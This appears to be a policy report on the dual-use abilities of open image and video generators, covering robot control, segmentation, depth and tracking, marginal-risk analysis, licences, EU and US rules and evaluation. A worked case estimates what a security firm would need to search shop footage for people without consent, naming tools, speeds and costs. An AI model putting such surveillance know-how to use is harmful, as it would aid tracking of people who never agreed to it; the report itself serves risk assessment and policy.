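Robot recordings that include commands show a video model how commands relate to visible movement, and footage without commands helps it adapt to the look of robots. In *XPACE* (2026), further training on such footage alone reduced a controller's later error in predicting commands by 12.5%, and the first eighth of the footage gave about two-thirds of that gain.

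A model needs varied training data to learn which actions lead to which frames. Yu and colleagues trained inverse-dynamics models that received only the current image, the robot's position and the future frames. In tests on four new tasks, a separate video model tuned for each task supplied the future frames. An inverse-dynamics model trained only on successful demonstrations completed 21.5% of attempts. Adding 32,000 simulated clips in which the robot stopped, reversed or grabbed at the wrong moment raised this to 84.0%. The extra clips show what happens when the robot does something other than the single good action demonstrated for each situation. Similarly, DreamZero made 50% progress after 500 hours of varied recordings and 33% after 500 hours of repetitive ones.

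Wan already seems to have much of the ability to predict how a movement should look, and it learns the rest from the robot data. Motor control is therefore not a latent capability of Wan in the sense used for perception tasks.

How much training Wan needs to control a robot depends on where a user starts. Yu and colleagues' robot-video training took 32 B200 processors 14 days, or 10,752 GPU-hours, about four times as many as the larger Open Vision Banana V run. To make DreamZero, Ye and colleagues retrained all of Wan's denoiser because an adapter gave worse results. But they have released DreamZero's weights, and adapting it to new robots and tasks takes much less data. They used 55 recordings, about 30 minutes in all, to adapt it to a different two-armed robot, and it could then pick up objects it had not trained on. Training on 12 minutes of video of people doing the unfamiliar tasks,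 without any commands, raised DreamZero's progress on them from 38.3% to 54.3%.

### Limits

Most of the high scores come from simulation or from a few practised tasks. Yu and colleagues' robot succeeded about 92% of the time at making toast, finishing a small Rubik's cube and sorting cups, but it had 180 to 200 demonstrations of each task. There are also few real-world trials. In tests with new objects and movements, TAPESTRY completed 10 of 15 attempts and DreamZero completed 4. Collins and colleagues note that this difference is not statistically significant.

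DreamZero's memory covers about six seconds, so a long job needs another system to plan it. Ye and colleagues expect it to struggle with tasks that need sub-centimetre accuracy, such as inserting a key. *Cosmos Policy*, however, handled the slider of a plastic bag, which allows errors of only millimetres. Its optional planning compares several possible actions before each move. This raised its score on its two hardest tasks by 12.5 points, but it took about five seconds to choose two seconds of movement.

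Speed is less of a barrier than DreamZero suggests, since TAPESTRY runs on one consumer graphics card. But its single-step method depends on how CogVideoX was trained, and early attempts to transfer it to Wan were unstable. Tests are beginning to move beyond household chores. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026) covers four industrial tasks on two kinds of robot.

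## What do these capabilities add to tools that anyone can already download?

Perception and robot control are dual-use capabilities, meaning they can serve both useful and harmful purposes. Software that outlines people in video can help a car brake in time or help a government follow a protester. But a release makes the world more dangerous only if it lets someone do harm that they could not do as easily before. This extra harm is the release's marginal risk. For the perception abilities of open generators, the main comparison is with open specialist models such as SAM 3 and Depth Anything 3.

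### Marginal-risk analysis

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method with six steps, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security:

1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who would do it with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
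3. List the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given the existing tools and defences. The comparison can also be with a closed model or a more restricted release.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with the help of the models themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of using open models to find software vulnerabilities to be low, because attackers have long had automated tools for this and defenders can use the same models. They judged the marginal risk to be much higher for sexual pictures of real people made without their consent. Photoshop and face-swapping programs already existed, but a fine-tuned open image generator lets people without any skill make such pictures of a specific person, and defences are weak. There had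 already been several incidents. This harm comes from making pictures, which is what the generators are for, so it is weak evidence about the marginal risk of perception.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover risks that nobody has thought of. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds a "boiling frog" objection, that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If each of ten releases made a misuse 5% easier than the release before, no single step would look alarming, but the misuse would end up 63% easier. The report proposes deciding how much total risk is tolerable before comparing releases.

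*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives an example from text models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Other open models did about as well, so the marginal risk of releasing it looked small. But the best models on the test also scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

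The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also argues that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools, and that a comparison at release cannot settle how much harm will follow, partly because users can fine-tune the model later. For example, FLUX.2 Klein's perception abilities were modest until Jadon and colleagues published their recipe and tuned weights. The available tools also change. When Alibaba released Wan 2.2 in July 2025, SAM 3 did not exist, and its predecessor needed clicks, boxes or masks instead of a phrase. An analysis of video search at that time would have compared Wan with a weaker specialist tool than an analysis four months later.

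### Plausible misuses and the evidence for them

Four misuses follow fairly directly from what open generators can do after tuning.

| Possible misuse | What researchers have shown with open generators | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Searching footage for people or objects by description | Tuned video models outline a described target in short clips | Capability, on benchmarks |
| Mapping a place from pictures | Tuned models estimate depth, and probes recover camera movement | Capability, mostly for rooms, streets and single objects |
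| Tracking a person or vehicle | Tuned video models follow a target through a clip | Capability, within one clip |
| Guiding machines | Tuned video models control robot arms | Real use, but by researchers on household and factory tasks |

None of the studies behind the table documents a misuse, and each tests less than a harmful use would require. A model that can find "the woman in the red coat" cannot identify her without face recognition or some other source of identity. Following her from one camera to the next would require matching her across separate videos, but the tests score only a single clip. Mapping usually requires distances in metres, the part of depth estimation that open generators do worst. And a controller that often fails to finish an unfamiliar task with a robot arm is far from being able to steer a vehicle or drone.

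The best evidence on tracking people is informal, since it comes from chosen examples rather than a scored test. In *ReferEverything*, Bagchi, Bao and colleagues (2024) adapted two open video generators into REM, a system that outlines whatever a phrase describes. In fight scenes from films and cartoons, REM kept tracking characters who passed behind others or briefly left the picture, while two rival systems lost them.

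### The case that the addition is small

Anyone can download SAM 3 to find ordinary things in pictures. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that marks every object that matches a short phrase, such as "striped cat", and tracks each one through a video. On an H200, a data-centre graphics card, it processes a picture with more than 100 objects in 30 milliseconds. It can follow about five objects in video at close to real time. Meta's update, *SAM 3.1*, is about seven times faster with 128 objects.

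SAM 3 can also match most of the advantages that people attribute to generators. It is not designed for long descriptions or requests that need reasoning, but a language model can break those down into short phrases, check the resulting masks and try again. With the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL 72B doing this, SAM 3 scored 74.6 on ReasonSeg's validation set, about the same as the best tuned FLUX.2 Klein. SAM 3 also needs little data to learn a new kind of picture. On RF100-VL, a collection of unusual detection tasks, ten labelled examples per category raised its average precision from 15.2 to 36.5.

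The equivalent tool for mapping is Depth Anything 3, which estimates depth and camera position from any number of views. ByteDance Seed's *Depth Anything 3* reports that it improved on VGGT, the previous leader, by 35.7% in camera accuracy and 23.6% in geometric accuracy. The largest version has only 1.15 billion parameters, and specialized models like it make depth maps hundreds of times faster than a prompted image editor.

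The objection is therefore that a person with bad intentions would have little reason to choose a generator. The specialist tool is ready to use, needs less hardware and makes fewer mistakes on people and vehicles, the subjects that matter most for surveillance.

### The case that it matters

Nano Banana 2 is closed, so its high scores on comics, paintings and complicated requests show what open models might do in future, not what today's open releases add. There is separate evidence for tuned open models. Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash's tuned Stable Diffusion 2, for example, beat the original SAM on wires and other fine structures. Bagchi and colleagues trained another, REM, on ordinary labelled objects, then tested it on 145 TikTok clips of processes such as smoke spreading and glass shattering. The table gives the average IoU.

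| System | Starting point | IoU, % |
|---|---|---|
| REM | Wan, 14 billion parameters | 50.0 |
| REM | ModelScope, 1.4 billion parameters | 49.0 |
| VD-IT | ModelScope, with a new mask-drawing stage | 37.9 |
| GLUS | A language model combined with SAM 2 | 34.6 |
| UNINEXT | A specialist trained on more than ten labelled datasets | 28.7 |

REM and VD-IT share a base model, so the generator's training alone can't explain REM's lead. REM, like GenCeption, keeps the whole generator, including its decoder. In a smaller experiment, Bagchi and colleagues replaced the decoder with a newly trained one. The score fell from 40.0 to between 29 and 33, while results on familiar objects fell much less. The generator seems to have already linked words to many kinds of visual event, and adding new layers seems to have damaged that link.

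Tuning a generator can also take little labelled data. When trained on a single dataset of motion descriptions, REM still beat the best earlier system on that dataset's test by 6.3 points. Running a generator need not be slow either, because both REM and GenCeption produce their answer in one pass.

A single generator can also do several tasks. A tuned FLUX.2 Klein handles segmentation, depth and surface direction, and can still edit pictures. For most users this is a convenience, because joining two or three specialists is routine programming. The stronger argument for generators is that they may handle subjects for which no specialist exists. A specialist's developers have to choose what to label, whereas a generator has learned from whatever people film and describe. SAM 3 narrows this gap with four million labelled phrases, but Carion and colleagues restricted these to nouns with simple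 modifiers. Tuned video generators have the best claim to add something when a request depends on movement, such as "the man who puts down his bag".

### What the licences allow

Specialist perception models don't generally come with stricter terms than generators, even though their surveillance and military uses are more obvious.

Meta's *SAM License* (2025) bars the use of SAM 3 for activities subject to US arms-export rules, or for end uses that trade controls prohibit, "including those related to military or warfare purposes", espionage and weapons. This wording may rule out all military use, or only the military uses that trade law already prohibits. The clause does not mention surveillance, although users must comply with privacy law. Meta's *DINOv3 License* has the same military clause.

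ByteDance Seed offers the giant version of Depth Anything 3 for non-commercial use only. According to the third-party page *Depth Anything 3 (DA3) ONNX Weights*, the smaller versions come under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows use for any purpose.

Black Forest Labs also licenses two sizes of one model differently. It released the 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2 Klein under Apache 2.0. The model card, *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, lists out-of-scope uses without mentioning military use or surveillance, and adds that nothing in the card restricts the licence. The 9-billion-parameter version falls under the company's *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, which prohibits military purposes, biometric processing and surveillance, "including any research or development relating to surveillance". Read literally, those words would stop a safety researcher from measuring how well the model finds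 people in street footage.

Alibaba released Wan 2.2 under the Apache 2.0 license. Wan-AI's *Wan2.2 T2V A14B* includes a request that users not share content that harms people or breaks the law, but it has no term about military use or surveillance.

| Model | Type | Licence allows military use? | Licence allows surveillance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | Specialist | No, though the wording is ambiguous | Yes, within privacy law |
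| Depth Anything 3, smaller versions | Specialist | Yes | Yes |
| Depth Anything 3, giant | Specialist | No specific term; non-commercial use only | No specific term; non-commercial use only |
| FLUX.2 Klein 4B | Generator | Yes | Yes |
| FLUX.2 Klein 9B | Generator | No | No |
| Wan 2.2 | Generator | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means only that the licence doesn't prohibit the use; other laws still apply. SAM 3 is stricter than two of the generators on military use but no stricter on surveillance, and FLUX.2 Klein 9B has the strictest terms of all. The LTX-2 licence of January 2026, as ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces it, requires anyone who distributes the model or a tuned version to pass on its use restrictions. Tencent (2025) excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea from its HunyuanVideo 1.5 licence, so the licence gives people there no permission to use the model for any purpose.

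Such terms probably have little effect on people who intend harm. Kapoor and colleagues point out that use restrictions are hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore. Meta can terminate a SAM 3 licence and require the user to delete the model, but it cannot see what runs on a private computer. Meta also requires contact details from people who download SAM 3.1, which may discourage some of them.

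A developer can also change which uses it permits. Meta's licence for its Llama language models prohibited military use (Fortune, 2024), but in November 2024 Meta offered the models to US defence agencies. The offer extended to the agencies' private contractors, according to *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (Assaad, 2024).

Licence terms matter more to organisations that have lawyers and customers. A defence contractor that wanted to avoid a dispute with Meta could build on Wan 2.2 or a small Depth Anything 3 instead of SAM 3. For such a company, a generator's main advantage may be its permissive licence, even if the specialist model works better.

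### A worked case: searching video by description

Suppose a private security firm has thousands of hours of shop footage and wants to find every moment that fits a description, without the consent of the people filmed. The firm has one programmer and can rent a few graphics cards. The analysis starts with these details because a state agency would have more money and a lone stalker would have less skill.

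The risk is already considerable. Staff can watch the footage themselves, and open specialist models can search it for objects and types of clothing. The existing defences are privacy law, limits on who can see the footage and rules on how long the firm may keep it. Monitoring by a hosting company would not help, because the firm would run the model itself.

The fourth step is to determine what an open generator adds. REM is a good test case because Bagchi and colleagues reported its accuracy and the resources it needs. GenCeption has since scored higher, but the "specialist" it beat on motion descriptions was REM, which is itself a tuned version of Wan.

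| | REM (tuned generator) | SAM 3 (specialist) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Full descriptions, including movement and processes | Short noun phrases or marked examples; a language model can handle longer requests |
| Clips | Mostly a few seconds long in the tests | Up to 30 seconds |
| Published speed | 7.1 frames a second on an A100, for the smaller version | 30 milliseconds a picture on an H200 |
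| Preparation | 174 hours on four A100 cards, for the smaller version | None |
| Terms of the base model | Apache 2.0 for Wan 2.2, the successor to the Wan model in REM | SAM License |

No published score directly compares the quality of REM and SAM 3. Both papers use the BURST benchmark, but with different measures. REM scores 75.0 (J&F) on Ref-DAVIS, which uses descriptions of objects, and 60.3 on MeViS, which uses descriptions of movements. On its own video benchmark, SAM 3 reaches over 80% of the human score on a measure that combines finding and following objects. On the stricter cgF1, which penalises false alarms, it reaches 57% to 71% of the human score, depending on the type of video.

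False alarms matter greatly in a search because most clips don't contain the target. If 10 clips out of 10,000 contain it and a model wrongly marks something in 5% of the others, the firm gets about 500 wrong clips and at most 10 right ones. Carion and colleagues trained SAM 3 on misleading phrases to prevent this, and on pictures it scores 0.82 for detecting whether an object is present, compared with 0.94 for people. REM's tests use only clips in which annotators had already found the target, so they don't measure how often REM marks something when nothing in the clip matches the description.

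**Compute.** An hour of film at 24 frames a second has 86,400 frames. At REM's published speed, one search would take about 3 hours and 23 minutes. SAM 3 could check all the frames as separate pictures in 43 minutes, or one frame per second of film in under two minutes, though some of this gap is due to its newer card. Training REM would take 696 GPU-hours, or about \$1,250 at the early-2024 A100 rental price of \$1.80 an hour that Kapoor and colleagues quote. A firm could afford this, but SAM 3 costs nothing to prepare.

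Repeating REM's training requires labelled data and some experience with training large models. Using SAM 3 takes far less skill. A compressed copy, mlx-community's *sam3-8bit*, can track objects in a video with one command that names the file and a phrase describing the objects. Users have to split long footage into pieces, and SAM 3's labels for individual people would not carry over from one piece to the next without extra work.

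**Licence.** Neither licence stops the firm from surveillance as such. The difference would affect it only if it had a military customer.

The generator adds almost nothing to a search such as "red backpack". It is slower and takes more work to set up, and nobody has measured its false alarms. It may add something to a search that depends on movement. SAM 3 with a language model could attempt the same search, but Carion and colleagues tested that combination only on still pictures. To compare the two systems, someone would still need to run both on the same videos, including many in which the described event never happens.

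For the fifth step, restricting access to the footage and deleting it sooner would limit the harm whichever model the firm used. Making the generator refuse to produce masks would help little, because fine-tuning could restore the ability and SAM 3 would still be available.

The main uncertainty is how fast open video generators will improve. Bagchi and colleagues found that better generators usually made better segmenters, but they tested only models from 2025 or earlier. The conclusion also depends on the baseline. SAM 3 doubled the accuracy of earlier systems on its own benchmark, a much larger change than REM adds for ordinary searches. Analysts who look only at generators would find a small marginal risk and miss the larger change from SAM 3.

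### Benefits

The same comparison applies to benefits, which the six steps leave out. If a specialized tool can do a useful job better, the generator's ability to do it adds little. Robotics is an exception, because video generators have already reduced the number of demonstrations a robot needs.

The benefit is less certain in medical imaging. Open weights let a hospital analyse scans without sending them to another company, an advantage that Kapoor and colleagues stress for healthcare in general, but downloadable specialist models offer the same privacy. Generators might also help where labelled scans are scarce, though there is little evidence that they would do better than specialist models. On X-rays of luggage, the tuned Stable Diffusion 2 did worse than the original SAM. SAM 3 scored 55.4 for finding and outlining objects in the biology part of its benchmark, compared with 10.7 for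 Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5. Black Forest Labs also warns that FLUX.2 Klein 4B is "not intended or able to provide factual information". A hospital would have to take that warning seriously even if a tuned version did well in tests.

Detecting synthetic media is a better argument for open generators, because a segmentation model can't do the generator's job here. A researcher with the weights can make any number of pictures known to be fake and train a detector on them, although that detector may fail on newer generators. Jeong and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion models recognised the content of their own pictures much better than that of pictures from other versions, so a model may also respond to its own output in a way that a detector could measure. They did not test this as a detection method, and it would work best for generators whose weights are public.

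## What do developers and regulators check before an open release?

Developers who publish safety tests for image and video generators mostly test what the models generate, such as sexual images, violence and deepfakes of real people. They seldom test the models' perception. Which laws apply to a release mostly depends on how much computing power was used to train the model or the purpose for which its developer offers it, and neither is a good predictor of what the model can do after a few days of fine-tuning.

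### What open developers report

*Video Deepfake Abuse*, by Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, is the broadest survey of open video developers. It was first published in December 2025. They searched the technical reports and licences of ten model families, each with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, for safeguards against sexual deepfakes. The table's safety column uses their survey for the three video models and the developers' own documents for the two image models.

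| Model | Main advertised use | Safety measures reported | Perception or robotics among the advertised uses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | Making video | One sentence on filtering sexual content out of the training data | No |
| HunyuanVideo | Making video | A licence term against sexual deepfakes | No |
| LTX-Video | Film production | None | No |
| Qwen-Image | Posters, lettering and editing | A filter for sexual and violent training pictures | No, though the technical report describes depth and segmentation |
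| FLUX.2 [dev] | Making and editing pictures | Filtered data, safety training, and internal and outside tests for sexual content | No |

Of the ten video developers, only NVIDIA had published any detail about safety tests for sexual content. Its report on Cosmos describes red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output. None of the ten reported a staged release, which would have let the developer watch how people used a hosted version before publishing the weights. None reported testing a model after harmful fine-tuning, even though fine-tuned versions account for much of the misuse.

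Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers, and only the makers of CogVideoX replied. They said they had filtered the data and tested the model, but gave no details. The survey covered only English documents, so it may have missed some Chinese ones, and developers can run tests without publishing them. Still, sexual deepfakes are the best-documented misuse of these models, and developers publish little even about those. The lack of published tests for surveillance or robot control is therefore not evidence that developers checked for these capabilities and found nothing.

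The best evidence that a check before release can reduce misuse comes from Stable Diffusion. Stability AI filtered adult pictures out of the training data for version 2. On Civitai, a site where people share tuned models, Kamachee and colleagues counted 37,075 sexual variants of version 1 and 186 of version 2. These counts overstate the effect because people made far fewer variants of version 2 of any kind. The ratio of sexual to ordinary variants fell from about 0.49 for version 1 to 0.20 for version 2. Differences in design or in users' tastes may explain part of the fall.

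A filter like this removes one subject from the training data. It would do little to limit segmentation or depth estimation, which a generator can learn from ordinary photographs. Removing depth maps and masks would give the generator fewer examples of these tasks, but Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash's experiments suggest that it would still have the underlying ability to separate objects.

### How hosted developers treat wider risks

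Companies that host their generators publish more, usually in a system card or model card that describes a product's risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) considers four kinds of severe risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI treated persuasion as a concern because realistic video can help with impersonation and misinformation. It had no evidence of significant risk in the other three, which depend on a model interacting with computer systems, scientific knowledge or autonomous decisions. OpenAI considered such interactions "beyond Sora's scope as a video-generation tool".

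That conclusion was based on the product's intended use, and the card reports no experiment on autonomy. Outside testers in nine countries checked more than 15,000 generations, but they were looking for prohibited content and ways around the filters. The reasoning was sound for a hosted service that returned only finished clips. It would be much weaker for open weights, because a user can change what the model outputs, as DreamZero's developers did when they trained Wan to produce motor commands.

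OpenAI did expect video models to lead beyond film-making. In the launch post, *Sora is here* (2024), it presented Sora as a step towards models that can interact with the physical world. (The company withdrew the product in April 2026.)

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) is narrower than the first. It covers harmful content, the use of people's likenesses and the protection of minors, but doesn't mention autonomy or OpenAI's framework for severe risks. OpenAI had revised that framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025, and persuasion is no longer one of its three tracked categories. The card reports that in tests on six kinds of content, the safeguards blocked between 95.1% and 99.7% of unsafe videos. But those safeguards scan prompts, frames and sound on OpenAI's computers, so they would not protect an open release.

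Google has reported briefly on a wider set of risks. Its *Veo 2 Model Card* (2025) rates the risks from self-replication, tool use, cyberattacks and weapons as low. The *Veo 3 Model Card*, published in May 2025, reports "little evidence" of the first three and limited capability in weapons. Neither card describes the tests. Both mention robotics and computer vision only as fields that could use Veo's videos as training data. Later that year, Wiedemer and colleagues at Google published tests of Veo 3 on perception and mazes.

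Google made a rough marginal-risk comparison for deepfakes and concluded that Veo 3's were worse than those from dedicated tools. It published no such comparison for perception.

Newer products do more than draw pictures, which makes their wider risks harder to dismiss. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a mode in which the system reasons, uses tools and searches the web before it produces a picture. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* card, that video model can change what people in a clip say. Google restricted the feature while it studied the risks, which it could do because it hosts the model and had not published the weights.

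### When EU law treats a generator as general-purpose

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many other systems. Because that is hard to check, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a simpler test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

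A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for every training token, which in a video model is a small patch of compressed video. A 14-billion-parameter model such as the larger Wan would therefore cross the line after

$$\frac{10^{23}}{6 \times 14 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{12}$$

tokens, or 1.2 trillion. The Commission chose the threshold as typical of models with one billion parameters and a large amount of training data. The main open families have several times as many parameters, so most of them are probably above it.

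The guidelines are not binding, and the test has exceptions. A model that can only enlarge pictures or fill in damaged areas is not general-purpose, however much compute it took to train. A model below the compute threshold can still qualify as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

Evidence that a generator can perform perception tasks would matter mostly in these borderline cases. A developer would find it harder to argue that its generator was too narrow to qualify as a general-purpose model if the same weights could also segment street scenes and estimate depth. Such evidence would probably change nothing for Wan or FLUX.2, because both are likely to be general-purpose models already.

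### Open-source exemptions and fine-tuning

Providers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, for the authorities. They must also explain the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

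Open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative, unless they pose a systemic risk. A model qualifies only if its developer publishes the weights and information about its architecture and use, and its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and share it without payment. The European Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions in a licence, but not a ban on commercial use. Wan 2.2 and FLUX.2 Klein 4B, both under Apache 2.0, therefore appear to meet the licence condition, while FLUX.2 [dev] and Klein 9B do not.

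HunyuanVideo 1.5 is unusual because Tencent's licence excludes the EU. Under the guidelines, a developer that clearly excludes the EU market is not the provider there. A company that built the model into a product and sold it in the EU would become the provider and would also breach the licence.

Under the exemption, developers have the least duty to describe a model's capabilities when anyone is free to alter it. They must still publish the training summary, which could help outsiders check whether a model was trained on particular tasks if it is detailed enough to reveal a collection of depth maps or masks. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, but providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The later deadline applies to Wan 2.2, which was released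 in July 2025.

Someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the change is large. The Commission's indicative threshold is fine-tuning that uses a third of the compute that went into the original model. If they cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

Jadon and colleagues' 9B run, which gave FLUX.2 Klein most of its ability to segment, took 2,528 hours of processor time. If each processor averaged 40% of a top speed of about $10^{15}$ operations a second, the total was

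$$2{,}528 \times 3{,}600 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15} \approx 3.6 \times 10^{21}$$

FLOP, around a ninth of the fallback. By a similar estimate, Yu and colleagues used about $3.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to train Wan on robot video, just above the fallback. The test separates the two projects by compute alone, regardless of what either added to the model.

### Systemic risk

The EU AI Act's strictest duties, including adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity, apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. A 14-billion-parameter model would pass that threshold after training on about 120 trillion tokens. A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but not by pointing to its safeguards.

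The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. An annex to the Act lists criteria for the Commission to consider, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how easily it adapts to new ones, and how many people use it. These criteria capture unadvertised capabilities far better than a compute threshold does. Prompt-only tests help assess the first criterion, and fine-tuning experiments help assess the second.

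Even so, today's open generators are unlikely to qualify on the basis of their perception abilities. They still trail specialist models on most ordinary tasks, and even a specialist doesn't count as one of the most advanced AI models just for being good at segmentation. More detailed rules may take a while. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note prioritized reviewing the compute threshold in 2026 and postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria.

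### High-risk uses

A separate part of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those for biometrics, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It applies to finished systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the provider sets that purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under draft guidance from May 2026, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable, the system counts as high-risk unless the provider excludes the high-risk uses.

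If a security firm wanted to search shop footage with a tool built on Wan, the company that built the tool would have to classify the tool. Proof that a tuned version of Wan can follow people would not make Wan itself a high-risk system. Searching for a red backpack probably isn't biometric identification, which the draft guidance describes as matching people against a reference database. A tool that sorted people by bodily features might still fall under the rules on biometric categorisation.

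None of these duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometrics and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in products. It also moved the AI requirements for machinery, which could include robots, into the EU's machinery rules. Mayer Brown notes that the Commission has until August 2028 to write those requirements.

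### Federal policy in the United States

In 2023, President Biden ordered a study of open-weight models in a wider executive order on AI. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published its report in July 2024. The NTIA compared open weights with closed models and existing technology, and concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time. It recommended that the government collect evidence, look for signs of growing risk and be ready to act if they appeared.

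President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encourages open-weight models and leaves the decision to release them to developers. It calls for government evaluations of advanced models, mainly for cyberattacks and weapons, but sets no test that an image or video generator must pass before release. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The act does not regulate developers who publish model weights.

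### Export controls

US export controls cover dual-use software and can require an export licence before anyone sends it abroad, but they generally don't apply to published software, which is software its owner has made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting software on a website that anyone can use counts as publishing it. The exclusion therefore covers most open-weight releases, whatever the model can do, although an access gate or a restrictive model licence could raise doubts about whether a model counts as published.

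The US Commerce Department came closest to controlling weights directly in January 2025, with a rule for models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The rule exempted models with published weights, and in May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule. US controls would also have limited reach over the main open generators, because Alibaba and Tencent are Chinese, Black Forest Labs is German and Lightricks is Israeli.

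Export rules could apply to a privately tuned version of a public model, because the tuned version is not itself public. Suppose an American company downloads Wan, trains it to find military vehicles in drone footage and sells the result to a foreign buyer. Some entries on the control list cover only software that is "specially designed" for a listed purpose. Roughly, this means that the developer gave the software the particular properties that let it do what the entry describes, or made it for use with a listed item. The definition excludes some software, including some general-purpose software whose developer had no particular type of product in mind. The tuned model might meet such a definition even though the original Wan would not.

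A rule from January 2020 shows how narrow an entry can be. It covered software specially designed to train deep convolutional neural networks, an older type of image-recognition model, to analyse satellite and aerial pictures automatically. The software also had to do all of the following:

- let a user mark objects in the pictures through a graphical interface, to collect examples
- adjust the examples for scale, colour and rotation
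- train the network to detect the object from the examples
- find the object in new pictures by matching rotational patterns

The rule required exporters to get a licence for every country except Canada. It would almost certainly not have covered an open generator tuned to outline vehicles in satellite pictures, even if the generator found them more accurately than the software the rule did cover. Such a generator has no interface for marking examples, and most current generators use transformers, a different kind of network from the one the rule specified.

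The department made this rule under a temporary procedure. Such listings last a year, and the department can normally renew them only twice. The entry would therefore have lapsed by January 2023 unless the department gave it a special extension or moved it to a permanent category. An exporter would have to check the current control list to see whether any successor applies.

### Purpose, compute and capability

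Compute thresholds are a poor guide to a model's perceptual abilities, though they are appealing because a developer can estimate compute before training begins. FLUX.2 [dev] failed at depth estimation, while the smaller Qwen-Image-Edit succeeded. After tuning, the much smaller FLUX.2 Klein 4B was better at segmentation from indirect descriptions than either of those models was with prompts alone. Size is only one part of compute, but these differences have more to do with the training examples than with the amount of computation.

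Classifying a product by its intended purpose has a different weakness, because the developer chooses what purpose to advertise. The developer can avoid a stricter class by promoting the product only for film-making and excluding all other uses in its documentation. This is sensible when the exclusion reflects how people use the product. But the developer can't enforce the exclusion when the weights are open, and the rule gives it a reason not to look for other abilities or publish what it finds.

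Lawmakers have occasionally based rules on capability instead. Biden's 2023 order defined a dual-use model partly by whether it showed, or "could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that threaten security. That wording would have covered fine-tuning, but the definition also required at least tens of billions of parameters, which would have excluded FLUX.2 Klein. Its examples concerned weapons, cyberattacks and escape from human control.

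Since 2 December 2026, providers have had to follow the EU's new ban on "nudifier" systems. The ban covers systems sold for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that reach the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. A provider therefore cannot avoid the ban merely by advertising a system for another purpose. It is less clear how the ban applies to a developer who publishes only weights and not a finished system.

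Lawmakers can define non-consensual sexual images and prohibit them in almost every case. A similar ban would not work for perception capabilities, such as outlining a pedestrian in an image, because whether the outline does any harm depends on who uses it and why.

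## How should evaluators test for these capabilities, and what should follow from the results?

No accepted standard exists for testing what an image or video generator can do besides making pictures. Evaluators of language models have faced a similar problem for longer, and much of their advice is about how much elicitation to try before concluding that a model can't do something. Combining this advice with methods from research on generators gives six steps.

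NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, covers automated tests of language models by outside evaluators. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes how the institute tries to bring out a model's full abilities. The closest precedent for open weights is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), in which OpenAI fine-tuned its language model gpt-oss-120b for dangerous tasks before publishing the weights.

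| Step | Established or inferred? |
|---|---|
| 1. Audit the training data and the developer's claims | Checking for leaked test questions is established; searching for masks and depth maps is an extension of it |
| 2. Prompt in several wordings | Established for language models; researchers also do it with generators |
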